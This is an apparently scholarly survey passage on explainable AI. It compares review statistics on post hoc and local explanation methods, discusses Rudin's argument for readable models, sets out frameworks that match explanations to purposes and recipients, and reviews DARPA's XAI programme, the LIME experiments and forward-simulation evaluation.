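### Four counts

Nauta and colleagues searched twelve large AI conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with words such as "explaining" or "interpretable" in the title, and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. They sorted these papers by the four problems that Guidotti and colleagues had defined. Of the papers, 64% explained a single output (outcome explanation) and 30% inspected some general property of a model. Few built a readable imitation of a whole model. Three-quarters of the papers explained neural networks, while only 15% offered a method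 for any kind of model. The most common type of explanation was a plain set of feature scores (27%), followed by heatmaps. Post hoc methods were tied for most common with what Nauta and colleagues call built-in interpretability, a broad category that runs from small decision trees to neural networks with an attention mechanism.

Applied research relies much more on post hoc methods. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saarela and Podgorelec, 2024) covers 512 journal articles from January 2021 to February 2024 that applied explanation methods to practical tasks, such as diagnosing cancer, finding cracks in concrete or predicting which customers will leave. Of these articles, 53% gave only local explanations and 29% gave both local and global ones. Most (79%) used only post hoc methods, 12% used only models explainable by design, and 9% used both. SHAP and LIME were the most popular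 local methods, and studies of images often used Grad-CAM and related methods.

Islam and colleagues (2022) had reached a similar conclusion in *A Systematic Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 137 articles. Most of the articles explained neural networks with local, post hoc methods, but the specific methods varied widely. The review lists about a hundred, most of which appear in a single article, and even SHAP and Grad-CAM appear in only seven each.

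The fourth count, from *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), covers 82 healthcare studies in which participants assessed explanations of a working AI model. The studies came from a search of five databases in May 2024. Post hoc methods appeared in 51 studies, explainable models in 23, and explanations of the data, such as summaries of the patient records behind a prediction, in 20. Feature importance was the most common content, with 58 studies, compared with 10 for rules and 8 for counterfactuals.

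| Review | What it covers | Local explanations | Post hoc methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 conference papers that introduce a method, 2014–2020 | 64% | One of the two leading types |
| Islam and colleagues | 137 articles | Most | Most |
| Saarela and Podgorelec | 512 journal articles that apply a method, 2021–2024 | 53% local only, 29% local and global | 79% post hoc only, 9% mixed |
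| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | 82 healthcare user studies, nearly all from 2019 or later | 69 local only, 9 local and global | 51 |

The healthcare review also has the clearest figures on format. Of its 82 studies, 58 showed participants only pictures, 14 combined pictures with text, and 10 used only text. At most 35 studies worked with images or video, so at least 37 of the 72 that used pictures must have explained something else, such as tables of patient data, for which the picture is typically a chart rather than a heatmap.

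### What the counts miss

The table's percentages aren't directly comparable. In the healthcare review, a study counts under every kind of method it used, so 51, 23 and 20 add up to more than 82. Its figure for post hoc methods, 62% of the studies, includes those that also used another kind. The matching figure for the 512 applied articles is 88%, the sum of the 79% and the 9%. The difference between 62% and 88% still isn't evidence of a trend, because one review covers user studies in healthcare and the other covers applications in every field.

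The applied count almost certainly understates the use of readable models, because Saarela and Podgorelec searched for articles whose title, abstract or keywords contained "explainable artificial intelligence" or "XAI". A bank that scores loans by logistic regression, which adds up one weighted term per feature, has a fairly readable model, but its analysts have little reason to use either term. Saarela and Podgorelec acknowledge that countless papers use decision trees and logistic regression without listing them as explanation methods. Another error inflates the 12%. Deep neural networks made up 19% of the models that researchers described as explainable by design, which surprised Saarela and Podgorelec, but over two-thirds of these networks relied on visualisations, so they hardly explain themselves.

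Searching by title causes different gaps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which introduced the randomisation test for heatmaps, appeared at one of the twelve conferences in 2018, but its title contains none of the words that Nauta and colleagues searched for. The same is true of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients. Their count may therefore miss a good deal of work on feature attribution, most of it post hoc and local. They knew their search would miss papers and accepted this to keep irrelevant ones out.

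Publications are also a poor guide to what companies and hospitals use. A method that explains a million loan refusals a year adds nothing to these totals if nobody writes an article about it. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. Most of the deployed explanations they heard about helped engineers debug models and did not reach the people the models affected. The interviews are now old and covered purposes and obstacles more than market share, so they can't replace a count of deployed systems.

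None of the four searches ran later than May 2024, and only four of the 82 healthcare studies used text as data, so the counts are weak evidence about language models. Including sparse autoencoders and circuits would increase the lead of post hoc methods but could well reduce the lead of local ones. Counting every chatbot's written justification as an explanation would change the counts even more, and would probably make text the most common format.

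### Why so many methods are post hoc

Many developers believe that they have to trade accuracy for interpretability, so they train the most accurate model they can, which is usually opaque, and then need a post hoc method to explain it. The belief is reasonable for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and nobody has written a short list of rules about pixels that recognises cats.

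Deep learning does less to explain the use of post hoc methods on tabular data, where each column already means something to a person. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list 23 studies under SHAP (their text gives 17), 20 of which used tabular data. According to their lists of models, only three of those 20 used a neural network, while ten used tree-based models such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Deep learning was therefore not the reason most of these studies needed post hoc explanation, though the researchers may have had good reasons to prefer a forest to one readable tree.

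The choice of model also varies by field. Saarela and Podgorelec report that finance accounts for 1% of the applications that use neural networks, 6% of those that use tree-based models and 9% of those that use linear or logistic regression. They infer that people in finance are especially keen to understand their models. The data may matter just as much, since financial records usually come in tables and simple models often do well on tabular data.

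Post hoc methods are also convenient. A hospital that has bought a diagnostic model can't redesign it, but it may be able to run LIME on it. A developer can leave the explanation until the model is finished and avoid training and validating a second model. If this convenience matters, post hoc methods should be more dominant among people who apply explanations than among people who invent them, and the reviews roughly match this. Built-in interpretability rivals post hoc explanation among new methods but accounts for only 12% in applied articles. The comparison is rough because the two reviews cover different years and define the categories differently. Still, Saarela and Podgorelec complain that many authors treat explanations as an add-on to a finished model, and more than 58% of the articles they read did not evaluate the explanations.

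Ready-made software makes it easy to add explanations to a finished model. The SHAP package includes a version for any model and a faster one for tree-based models, so a researcher can produce a chart without understanding how either computes its scores. Software could also explain a mismatch between the reviews. Only 15% of the new methods in the conference papers work on any kind of model, but SHAP and LIME, which do, dominate the applied articles, perhaps because a tool that works on any model is worth packaging and learning. Saarela and Podgorelec suggest instead that researchers favour SHAP for its mathematical guarantees. That may be true of some, but researchers who skip evaluation are unlikely to have chosen a method for its guarantees, and those guarantees do not make SHAP's scores a good guide to what would change a decision.

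### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin thinks this convenience has done harm. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read. She proposes a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

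She first argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives it can't tell whether it is wrong in their case. In the loan example, the rule "approve if income is high" is wrong only for the applicant with a high income and high debt, who would most like to know why the bank refused her.

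Rudin also rejects the trade-off, at least for tables with meaningful columns. She argues that simple and complex models tend to perform about equally once analysts have prepared such data well. A readable model can even be more accurate, because its developers can see what it gets wrong, correct the data and train it again. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Three short if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

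She offers a general reason to expect such results. When many different models fit the same data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable. This makes a readable model worth searching for, but it does not guarantee that one exists for a particular problem, and the search can be computationally hard. In the loan example, the search is easy. A tree that checks whether income is high and then whether debt is low, and approves only if both are true, makes the same four decisions as the bank's formula. The bank would lose the scores, which it might want for setting interest rates, but it would no longer need SHAP to explain a refusal.

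A readable model can also let people correct it directly. In one study from the healthcare review, health experts inspected the risk functions of a model that was explainable by design and could remove any they considered problematic. A chart of SHAP values might have made them suspicious of the same functions, but editing the chart would not have repaired the model. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found only this one study of auditing among the 82 they reviewed.

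One reply to Rudin is that researchers can easily claim a model is readable by design but struggle to keep it readable. Nauta and colleagues note that some researchers skip evaluation because they consider their model inherently interpretable, and cite a proposal by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg to hold such models to the same standards as post hoc methods. For example, Rudin and her colleagues built a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, so a person can see which comparisons count towards the result. But a deep network still computes how similar two parts are, and a person can't read that step. This criticism applies much less to the three COMPAS rules.

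*In Defence of Post-hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies differently. It accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate how a black box reaches its outputs, but argues that they are still useful. They can help clinicians learn how a system behaves, improve the combined accuracy of doctor and model, and help the doctor justify a decision based partly on the model's advice. Medicine relies on many approximations, and it is useful for a doctor to learn that a model tends to fail on blurred scans, even if the explanation omits most of the computation.

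Experiments can test the claim about accuracy, and user studies so far have had mixed results. The claim about justification is weaker. Suppose a heatmap highlights a tumour, but the network based its diagnosis on a mark left by the scanner. The doctor may have her own good grounds for treating the tumour, but the heatmap has given her a false reason to trust the network's diagnosis, which she might otherwise have questioned.

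The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Rudin's rule applies where a readable model performs equally well, while Hatherley and colleagues mainly defend explanations of systems that remain black boxes. Their argument is most persuasive for scans, where a readable model may not be as accurate. For tables of patient data, Rudin has the better argument, and developers should at least train a readable model for comparison before using SHAP.

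### Why explanations are local and visual

The supposed trade-off can't explain why local explanations dominate, since post hoc methods can be global too. Nauta and colleagues guess that users and developers may care more about particular decisions than about a model in general, or that global methods may be harder to develop. Islam and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, reporting that global imitations of a model lose accuracy. A simple global imitation is harder to get right than a local explanation because it has to hold for everyone, not just for one applicant and perhaps others like her.

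Local methods seem to be common mainly because people want reasons for individual decisions. This fits the fields involved, since doctors treat one patient at a time, banks decide on one application at a time, and data-protection law has encouraged explanations of single decisions. The difficulty of global methods can't be the whole reason, because some are easy to use. Partial dependence plots, for example, come with common software and don't require a second model that imitates the first, yet at least 82% of the 512 applied articles used local explanations.

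Local methods can also supply a rough global explanation at little extra cost, which may be why so many articles report both. For example, take the SHAP values of all four kinds of loan applicant, compared with the average score of 40:

| Applicant | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | −20 | −10 |
| Low income, low debt | −30 | +10 |
| High income, high debt | +20 | −20 |
| High income, low debt | +30 | +20 |

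The absolute values average 25 for income and 15 for debt. A researcher could report these averages as a ranking of what matters to the bank overall, without running another method. The ranking would not show that the effect of debt depends on income.

Explanations of single outputs are also easy to display, because each needs only a short bar chart or one coloured photograph, which fits in a journal column. But the recipient may not understand them. In a 2022 article that Saarela and Podgorelec reviewed, Arrotta and colleagues studied a system that recognises people's activities from sensor data. They thought their heatmaps might inform data scientists but would be hard for anyone else to follow, so they added a component that turned the heatmaps into sentences.

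A picture explaining one case also helps promote the method that produced it. Researchers can choose a photograph in which the heatmap covers the dog and let readers judge for themselves, whereas a global explanation rarely offers such an obvious success. Among the 312 papers that introduced a method, 33% offered only examples of this kind as evidence. The share was roughly half at the more application-oriented conferences and 20% to 30% at the more theoretical ones, and it fell over the period. Of all the papers, 58% included some quantitative test, but Nauta and colleagues found that 73 papers measured just one property of their explanations, often plausibility, meaning whether the explanations agreed with what people already believed. Some 22% of the papers included a user study, a share that hardly changed from year to year, and less than a quarter of those studies involved experts in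 the relevant field. This implies that only about 16 of the 312 new methods were tested with the kind of specialist who might have to rely on them.

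## Sorting methods by purpose and by recipient

A doctor and a rejected loan applicant may want different things from an explanation, so a method that works for one can fail the other. Stage, access and scope don't capture this difference because they describe only the method and the model. Several surveys therefore also sort methods by purpose, meaning why someone wants an explanation, and by recipient.

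### Three lists of purposes

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, a 2018 survey by Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada, gives the shortest of the well-known lists of reasons for explaining a model: to justify its decisions, to control it, to improve it, or to discover something new from what it has learned. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues listed nine goals and matched them with five audiences: domain experts and other users, developers, people affected by decisions, managers, and regulatory bodies. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan reviewed 226 papers for *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2020) and divided eight goals among three groups of users.

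| List | Purposes | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Adadi and Berrada | Justify, control, improve, discover | Not specified |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Trustworthiness, causality, transferability, informativeness, confidence, fairness, accessibility, interactivity, privacy awareness | One or more of the five audiences for each goal (for fairness, affected people and regulators) |
| Mohseni and colleagues | Algorithmic transparency, trust and reliance, bias mitigation, privacy awareness | AI novices |
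| | Model visualisation and inspection, model tuning and selection | Data experts, including specialists such as doctors |
| | Model interpretability, model debugging | AI experts |

The lists overlap less than one might expect. A developer clearly fits in the second and third, but a regulator clearly fits only in the second. The refused applicant is hard to place in the third. She is presumably a novice, but Mohseni and colleagues define novices as people who use AI products in daily life, and she doesn't use the model that the bank applied to her.

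The lists also mix different kinds of purpose. Wanting transparency is nearly the same as wanting an explanation, whereas wanting to debug a model is a reason for wanting one. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) separates these by dividing people's needs into goals, objectives and tasks. For example, a developer might work out how much low debt adds to the score (a task) to debug the model (an objective) and understand it better (a goal). This is tidier, but the developer still has to find a method for the task.

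### The IBM toolkit's decision tree

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presented an open-source IBM toolkit with eight explanation methods and a small decision tree for choosing among them. The user first chooses between a static and an interactive explanation, then between explaining the data and explaining the model. For a model, the user chooses between a local and a global explanation, and between one that comes from the model itself and one from a post hoc method. The last choice is between similar cases and features for a local post hoc explanation, or between a surrogate model and a visualisation for a global one.

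Arya and colleagues follow three people with questions about a bank's loan model through the tree. A loan officer who wants to check an approval chooses similar cases, and the toolkit finds comparable applicants whom the bank also approved. A refused applicant chooses features and gets the Contrastive Explanations Method, which looks for features that are sufficient for the decision and features that must be absent for it. In the invented loan model, the applicant with a high income and high debt would learn that the bank refused her because her debt was not low. An executive who wants to know whether the model is reasonable overall chooses a global surrogate.

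A regulator would probably follow the same route through the tree as the executive, since Arya and colleagues write that regulators need to understand the system as a whole. She would get the rule "approve if income is high and debt is low". The tree serves the developer less well, because none of its questions is about confidence, and Arya and colleagues suggest in their introduction that she may want to know where the model is more or less confident.

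The tree is easy to use for someone who already knows what kind of explanation she needs. But it doesn't take into account what the explanation is for, so somebody has to work out which type suits the purpose before using it. Arya and colleagues acknowledge that this will usually be a data scientist acting on the recipient's behalf.

The branches are also too coarse for the applicant. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are all on the same branch, although she could learn from a counterfactual, but not from her SHAP values, that low debt is enough.

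### A bank of user questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treated an explanation as an answer to a question. They took the existing families of methods, worked out which questions each could answer, and arrived at nine categories. Three of these concern the model's input, output and performance, and mostly call for a description of the system. The other six correspond to explanation methods:

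| Question | Loan example | Methods that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work? | What does the bank reward? | Global feature scores, surrogate trees or rules |
| Why this output? | Why did the bank refuse me? | Local feature scores, heatmaps, similar cases |
| Why not another output? | Why didn't it approve me? | Counterfactuals, surrogate trees or rules |
| What if the input changed? | What would I score with low debt? | Plots of the output against a feature |
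| How could the output become that? | What would get me the loan? | Counterfactuals, plots of the output against a feature |
| How could it stay like this? | What could change without my losing the loan? | Local rules, similar cases |

The developer and the regulator do better here than with the tree. The developer can ask how the model works, what happens if she changes an input, and how often the model is wrong. The regulator can ask the same questions, as well as where the training data came from and whether it left out any important groups.

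To see what users ask, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Of the 46 that did not, 22 were too specific to one product. The rest included questions about how the system would change over time, what a term meant, and what had happened to other users. When the designers ranked the categories, "why" questions often came near the top, and performance repeatedly came at the bottom.

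One designer had tried LIME on a tool for clothing sales. LIME could answer a "why" question by attributing a prediction of poor sales to a boot cut, but she had a "what if" question about whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these results come from designers speaking for their users, all at one company and mostly about products for important decisions. The same question can also call for different answers. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her may be looking for a mistake to contest or for advice on her next application. Liao and colleagues found that users' needs depended on their motivation, their knowledge and the decision at hand, among other things. In a follow-up paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao, Pribić and colleagues made users' questions the starting point for the whole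 design process and tried this process on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

### From an explanation to a satisfied need

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) searched more than 100 publications for things that explanations are supposed to achieve and compiled a list of 29, from acceptance to verification. They assigned these to five classes of stakeholder: users, developers, affected parties, deployers (who decide to introduce a system) and regulators. Where a publication didn't say who had a particular need, they made what they call "mostly common-sense" assignments.

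Their model is a chain. A method provides information, the information changes a person's understanding, and the understanding helps to satisfy a need. Circumstances such as time pressure can weaken the links. To choose a method, one works backwards from the need:

| | Refused applicant | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | To judge the refusal and perhaps reverse it | To verify that the model works as intended | To judge whether the bank treats people fairly |
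| Understanding | Low debt would have been enough | How income and debt combine | How the bank decides in general, and with what results |
| Information | A counterfactual | The formula or the four scores | The decision rule and approval rates by group |
| Likely method | A counterfactual search | Reading the model or querying it | A global explanation plus a statistical audit |

The chain is most useful for finding out why an explanation failed. If the applicant gets SHAP values, she lacks the information she needs. If she gets the formula, she has the information but may not understand it. If she understands it and still has no loan, a better explanation won't help her.

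Regulators may also need someone else to run the method. Langer and colleagues suggest that an expert user or a developer could examine the system and pass suitable information on to them. This is practical, but if the expert works for the bank, the regulator depends on an employee of the company she is investigating.

However, the last step of the chain doesn't specify a method. The last row of the table requires knowledge of the methods, and Langer and colleagues say that matching needs to methods in detail is far too much for one paper.

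### Where the matching fails

Researchers often propose one method for several purposes. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals for understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a better one next time. LIME's inventors wanted to help users decide whether to trust a model, but Mohseni and colleagues classify the LIME paper under model interpretability for AI experts. Experts also seem to be the main users in practice, since most of the deployed explanations in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* served engineers and data scientists. A label such as "for end users" may therefore describe who a method's inventors hoped would use it rather than who does.

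Purposes can also conflict, even when the output and the recipient are the same. Suppose the bank's records include a debt that the applicant has already repaid. If the bank wants her to accept the refusal, it can tell her that her debt was too high, and she may believe it. But to find the mistake, she needs to see the figure the bank used.

Langer and colleagues describe an example of this conflict. In an earlier experiment, extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but reduced people's acceptance of it. That result might please a regulator but not the employer. The designers in Liao and colleagues' study reported that product teams often worry about users trusting a system too little and want explanations to increase adoption. This goal differs from helping users trust the system only when trust is warranted. Mohseni and colleagues cite research on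 explanations designed to deceive users for someone else's benefit.

An honest explanation can serve one purpose and harm another. A candidate who learns exactly why she got a low score on a hiring test may be able to game it next time, which would make the test less useful to the employer. Langer and colleagues conclude that someone has to weigh these conflicting needs case by case, and that some needs may not be morally or legally justified.

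Fairness is the clearest case where an explanation may not be enough. Suppose half of the bank's male applicants have a high income but only a quarter of its female applicants do, and half of each group has low debt regardless of income. The bank then approves 25% of the men and 12.5% of the women. A regulator couldn't discover this from the formula alone, because sex isn't one of its inputs. She needs data on the applicants, a legal or moral standard for deciding whether the difference is unfair, and the power to make the bank change its model if it is.

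Langer and colleagues distinguish between knowing whether a system is fair and the system being fair. An explanation can directly help people judge a system's fairness, but it helps make the system fair only if somebody acts on it. Of the 34 publications they list as linking explanations to fairness, 31 did not investigate the link empirically.

### Buchholz's means-end account

In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) argues that researchers disagree about methods largely because they pursue different ends. He asks them to specify the topic (what to explain), the stakeholder (to whom), the goal (why) and the instrument (how). An instrument is appropriate if and only if it helps to explain that topic to that stakeholder, and the resulting explanation must serve the goal. Anyone choosing a method should therefore start with the goal and work backwards.

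Buchholz includes the topic as well as the recipient because the same person can need different explanations. For example, a loan applicant interested in machine learning might ask both why the bank refused her and how the model works internally.

The account deals well with the problem that one method can be used for many purposes. Buchholz applies it to counterfactuals and concludes that they suit an applicant who wants to identify and contest an adverse decision, but not one who wants to reverse it. He relies on an argument by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues that counterfactuals ignore causal relationships. For example, the applicant with a high income and high debt might sell her car to pay off the debt, then lose her job because she can't get to work. Her score would fall from 40 to 20 even though she followed the advice to lower her debt.

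But the judgment about counterfactuals rests on the causal argument, and the framework only shows where to apply it. Experiments are usually needed to find out whether a method actually helps a certain kind of person reach a certain goal. Buchholz also accepts that several methods will usually remain suitable however precisely one describes the goal, so the framework narrows the choice but doesn't settle it.

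A more practical difficulty is that somebody has to specify the end first. Buchholz criticises the EU's data-protection regulation and its draft AI Act for requiring transparency without saying precisely what explanations should achieve. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* reports that companies, too, sometimes treated explainability as merely a box to tick. Analysing means can't help an organisation that has no end in mind. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) describes a proposed solution in which data scientists ask people what they want to achieve instead of which explanation they would like.

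Buchholz's account also has no rule for conflicts between goals. If the bank wants acceptance and the applicant wants to find an error, he can name a suitable instrument for each but can't say whose goal should prevail. When privacy or proprietary software makes a suitable instrument unavailable, he holds that people still ought to use it in principle. This is consistent, but it doesn't help an outsider who can't get access to the model.

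### Who the lists leave out

Almost all of these recipients are individuals. Adadi and Berrada list purposes without naming recipients. Mohseni and colleagues sort people into three groups by expertise. Arya and colleagues define the consumers of explanations as people who interact with an AI system, and their worked examples are one officer, one applicant and one executive. Most of the questions that Liao and colleagues collected are ones a single user would ask. Buchholz borrows a classification into creators, operators, executors, decision-subjects and data-subjects, which are roles that one person can fill.

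Regulators are the main exception, but only a partial one. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list regulatory bodies, which are institutions, while Langer and colleagues describe their class of regulators as made up of ethicists, lawyers and politicians. Langer and colleagues allow that affected parties may be groups, but they say in a footnote that they generally speak of single stakeholders, each representing a class. This simplification is reasonable when the members of a class want the same thing, but it leaves out any need that people have only as a group. For example, the women in the fairness example are affected by a difference in approval rates that can't be seen in any individual refusal.

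Some other lists include organisations. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts banks and other institutions among its stakeholders. However, its example is a company that gives explanations to rejected job applicants, so the company is as much a provider as a recipient. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) goes furthest, adding advocacy groups as well as verification and insurance bodies, which it describes as intermediaries between developers and regulators.

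The focus on individuals persists even in work on regulation. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) examines how explanation methods could help organisations comply with the AI Act. It adopts the five classes from Langer and colleagues and covers only explanations designed with end users' comprehension and stakeholders' needs in mind.

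## Why one person's understanding, trust and prediction became the target

Explanation systems served single users long before deep learning. Mycin answered a doctor's "why" questions, and van Lent and colleagues wrote in 2004 about explaining a soldier's behaviour to "the user". After 2016, the usual test of an explanation became a single user's understanding, trust and ability to predict the model. American defence funding, the example of LIME, the cost of experiments and laws on automated decisions may all have contributed. But researchers rarely say why they study individuals instead of groups, so any account of their motives is partly inference.

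### DARPA's programme and its psychological model

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began a four-year Explainable AI programme in May 2017. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, define its target as an end user who depends on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions and therefore needs to understand the system's rationale. Their examples include an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. David Gunning, who managed the programme, told TechTalks that they had decided early on to focus on the lay user (*Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, 2019).

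DARPA deliberately chose the individual user as its target. Gunning and Aha justify this choice by saying that the military expects its personnel to work with autonomous systems and wants them to know when to rely on those systems. This reason fits an operator much better than a loan applicant, who has to live with a model's decision but never uses the model.

Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. That team's model appears in the work of Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. It says that a good and satisfying explanation improves the user's mental model, meaning her understanding of the system. A better mental model then leads her to trust the system appropriately and to perform better with it. Each step has its own measures:

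| Step | What researchers measure | Example with a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Its clarity and completeness, and the user's satisfaction | She agrees that the explanation has enough detail |
| Mental model | Whether she can describe the system or predict what it will do | She predicts that the model will refuse an applicant with high debt |
| Performance | How well she does her task with the system | She approves more of the applicants who go on to repay |
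| Trust | Whether she relies on the system when she should | She overrules a refusal caused by an outdated debt record |

Hoffman and colleagues present this chain as a hypothesis and cite evidence against treating its steps as interchangeable. In one study, people controlled a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong. In another, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour any better.

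Hoffman and colleagues also had thin evidence for their satisfaction questionnaire. At a DARPA meeting, 35 researchers and practitioners judged whether its items were relevant. Eight volunteers from the lead institute then rated good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but not statistically significant by the usual threshold. Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the questionnaire was valid.

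Their paper opens with a decision maker who relies on a model and has to convince the executives who approve it, and who may also have to justify its results to shareholders and regulators. None of these people appear in the psychological model. The programme's literature review, by Mueller and colleagues, also covers research on teams, whose members need shared knowledge and must be able to predict each other's actions. The psychologists therefore knew about explanation in groups, but neither document gives their reason for modelling a single user. They may have done so because it was easier.

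By the end of the programme, its managers had a broader view of who explanations were for. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that a doctor would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a medical review board. Matt Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, lists policymakers and regulators as users in his slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. The experiments were narrower, and some 10,800 of the roughly 12,700 participants worked through a study unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

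Gunning and colleagues say the programme prompted research elsewhere, but they ran it, so their claim is weak evidence of its influence. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, provides better evidence. Its overview of earlier work includes the same four classes of measures: goodness, satisfaction, mental models and performance. This suggests that the programme's vocabulary lasted, though other researchers might have chosen to study individuals without the programme.

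### Two kinds of trust in the LIME paper

LIME came out before DARPA's programme began, so the programme can't be the reason LIME addressed individuals. Gunning and Aha cite LIME as an example of the research DARPA hoped to build on.

Ribeiro and colleagues start by claiming that people won't use a model or a prediction they don't trust. They distinguish two kinds of trust. Trusting a prediction means being willing to act on it, as when a doctor treats a patient for flu because a model diagnosed it. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably once deployed. In a hospital, the second kind might matter most to a purchasing committee, but the paper has a single user make both judgements.

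For trust in a prediction, Ribeiro and colleagues propose one LIME explanation. For trust in a model, they propose several, selected by a procedure called submodular pick. It first gives every feature *j* an importance

I_j = √(Σ |W_ij|)

where W_ij is the feature's weight in the explanation of case *i*, and the sum runs over all cases. It then repeatedly picks the case that adds the most importance not yet covered. Suppose the explanation of one newsgroup post contains "Posting" and "Host", that of a second post contains both words and "Re", and that of a third contains only "God", all with weights of 1. "Posting" and "Host" each have an importance of about 1.4, and the other two words have 1. The procedure picks the second post first, since it covers 3.8, and then the third, because the first would add nothing new.

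Submodular pick limits the number of posts it selects to suit the user's time and patience. It thus uses a series of local explanations that one person can read to assess the whole model, which may have helped local methods become popular for judging whole models too.

The paper's first experiments used simulated users. In one, the researchers marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy. The simulated user rejected a prediction if LIME's simple model gave a different answer without those features. LIME led to better verdicts than three other ways of choosing the important features, but the result applies to real users only if they recognise bad features and reason in the same way.

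Ribeiro and colleagues then asked online workers to choose between two versions of the Christianity-or-atheism classifier. The first had learned from the original posts, including headers, and the second from a cleaned version. The first was more accurate on held-back posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Each worker saw explanations for a handful of posts, and most identified the classifier that worked better on the web pages.

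In a second test, online workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. Ten people each produced a new classifier, five more people edited each of those, and a third round brought the number of classifiers to 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although each worker spent only a few minutes per round and none needed to know machine learning. Three people contributed to each final classifier, but they worked one after another and never discussed their choices.

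In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues used a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

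The change was striking, but the test had no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow just because they saw the pictures twice. The test also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations make people trust the right models or merely make them more suspicious.

LIME became one of the most widely used explanation methods, and its experiments were easy to imitate. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) presents one of these experiments as a good example of testing with people. Later researchers probably copied the set-up along with the method, but this is an inference from LIME's popularity.

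### Measures that suit one online participant

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim gave researchers a standard vocabulary for such tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They distinguish three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Who takes part | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People doing the real task | Loan officers assess applications with and without explanations |
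| Human-grounded | People doing a simplified task | Online participants predict the bank's decisions on invented applicants |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody, since a formal measure replaces human judgement | A program counts the conditions in a rule |

The first level gives the most relevant results but is the hardest to carry out. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), researchers who explain language models rarely attempt it because it takes so long. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) adds that the right participants are hard to find, which is the main motivation for human-grounded tests. Researchers can run those tests with online workers, who are much quicker and easier to recruit than specialists such as loan officers.

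*Explain To Decide* (2023) lists three examples of human-grounded tests. In a binary forced choice, the participant picks the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, she predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, she says how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output.

Forward simulation has obvious advantages for an online study. The model itself supplies the correct answers, so a computer can mark them at once:

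score = number of correct predictions / number of predictions

Prediction tasks don't require an expert to judge whether a participant has really understood. Hoffman and colleagues recommend them as a "frugal" way to look into a mental model, but they also want participants to state their confidence and justify their predictions, and someone would have to read those answers.

Suppose a participant learns the rule "approve if income is high" for the loan model and uses it to predict the decision for all four kinds of applicant. She gets three right, or 75%. Another participant who has learned nothing and always answers "refused" also scores 75%, since the bank approves only one kind of applicant. The score is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless researchers choose the test cases carefully and report the score that guessing would achieve.

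Forward simulation also measures whether someone can predict the model, which is different from whether she can do her job. Turek describes a study in which radiologists were better at predicting an algorithm's output than at identifying the medical condition.

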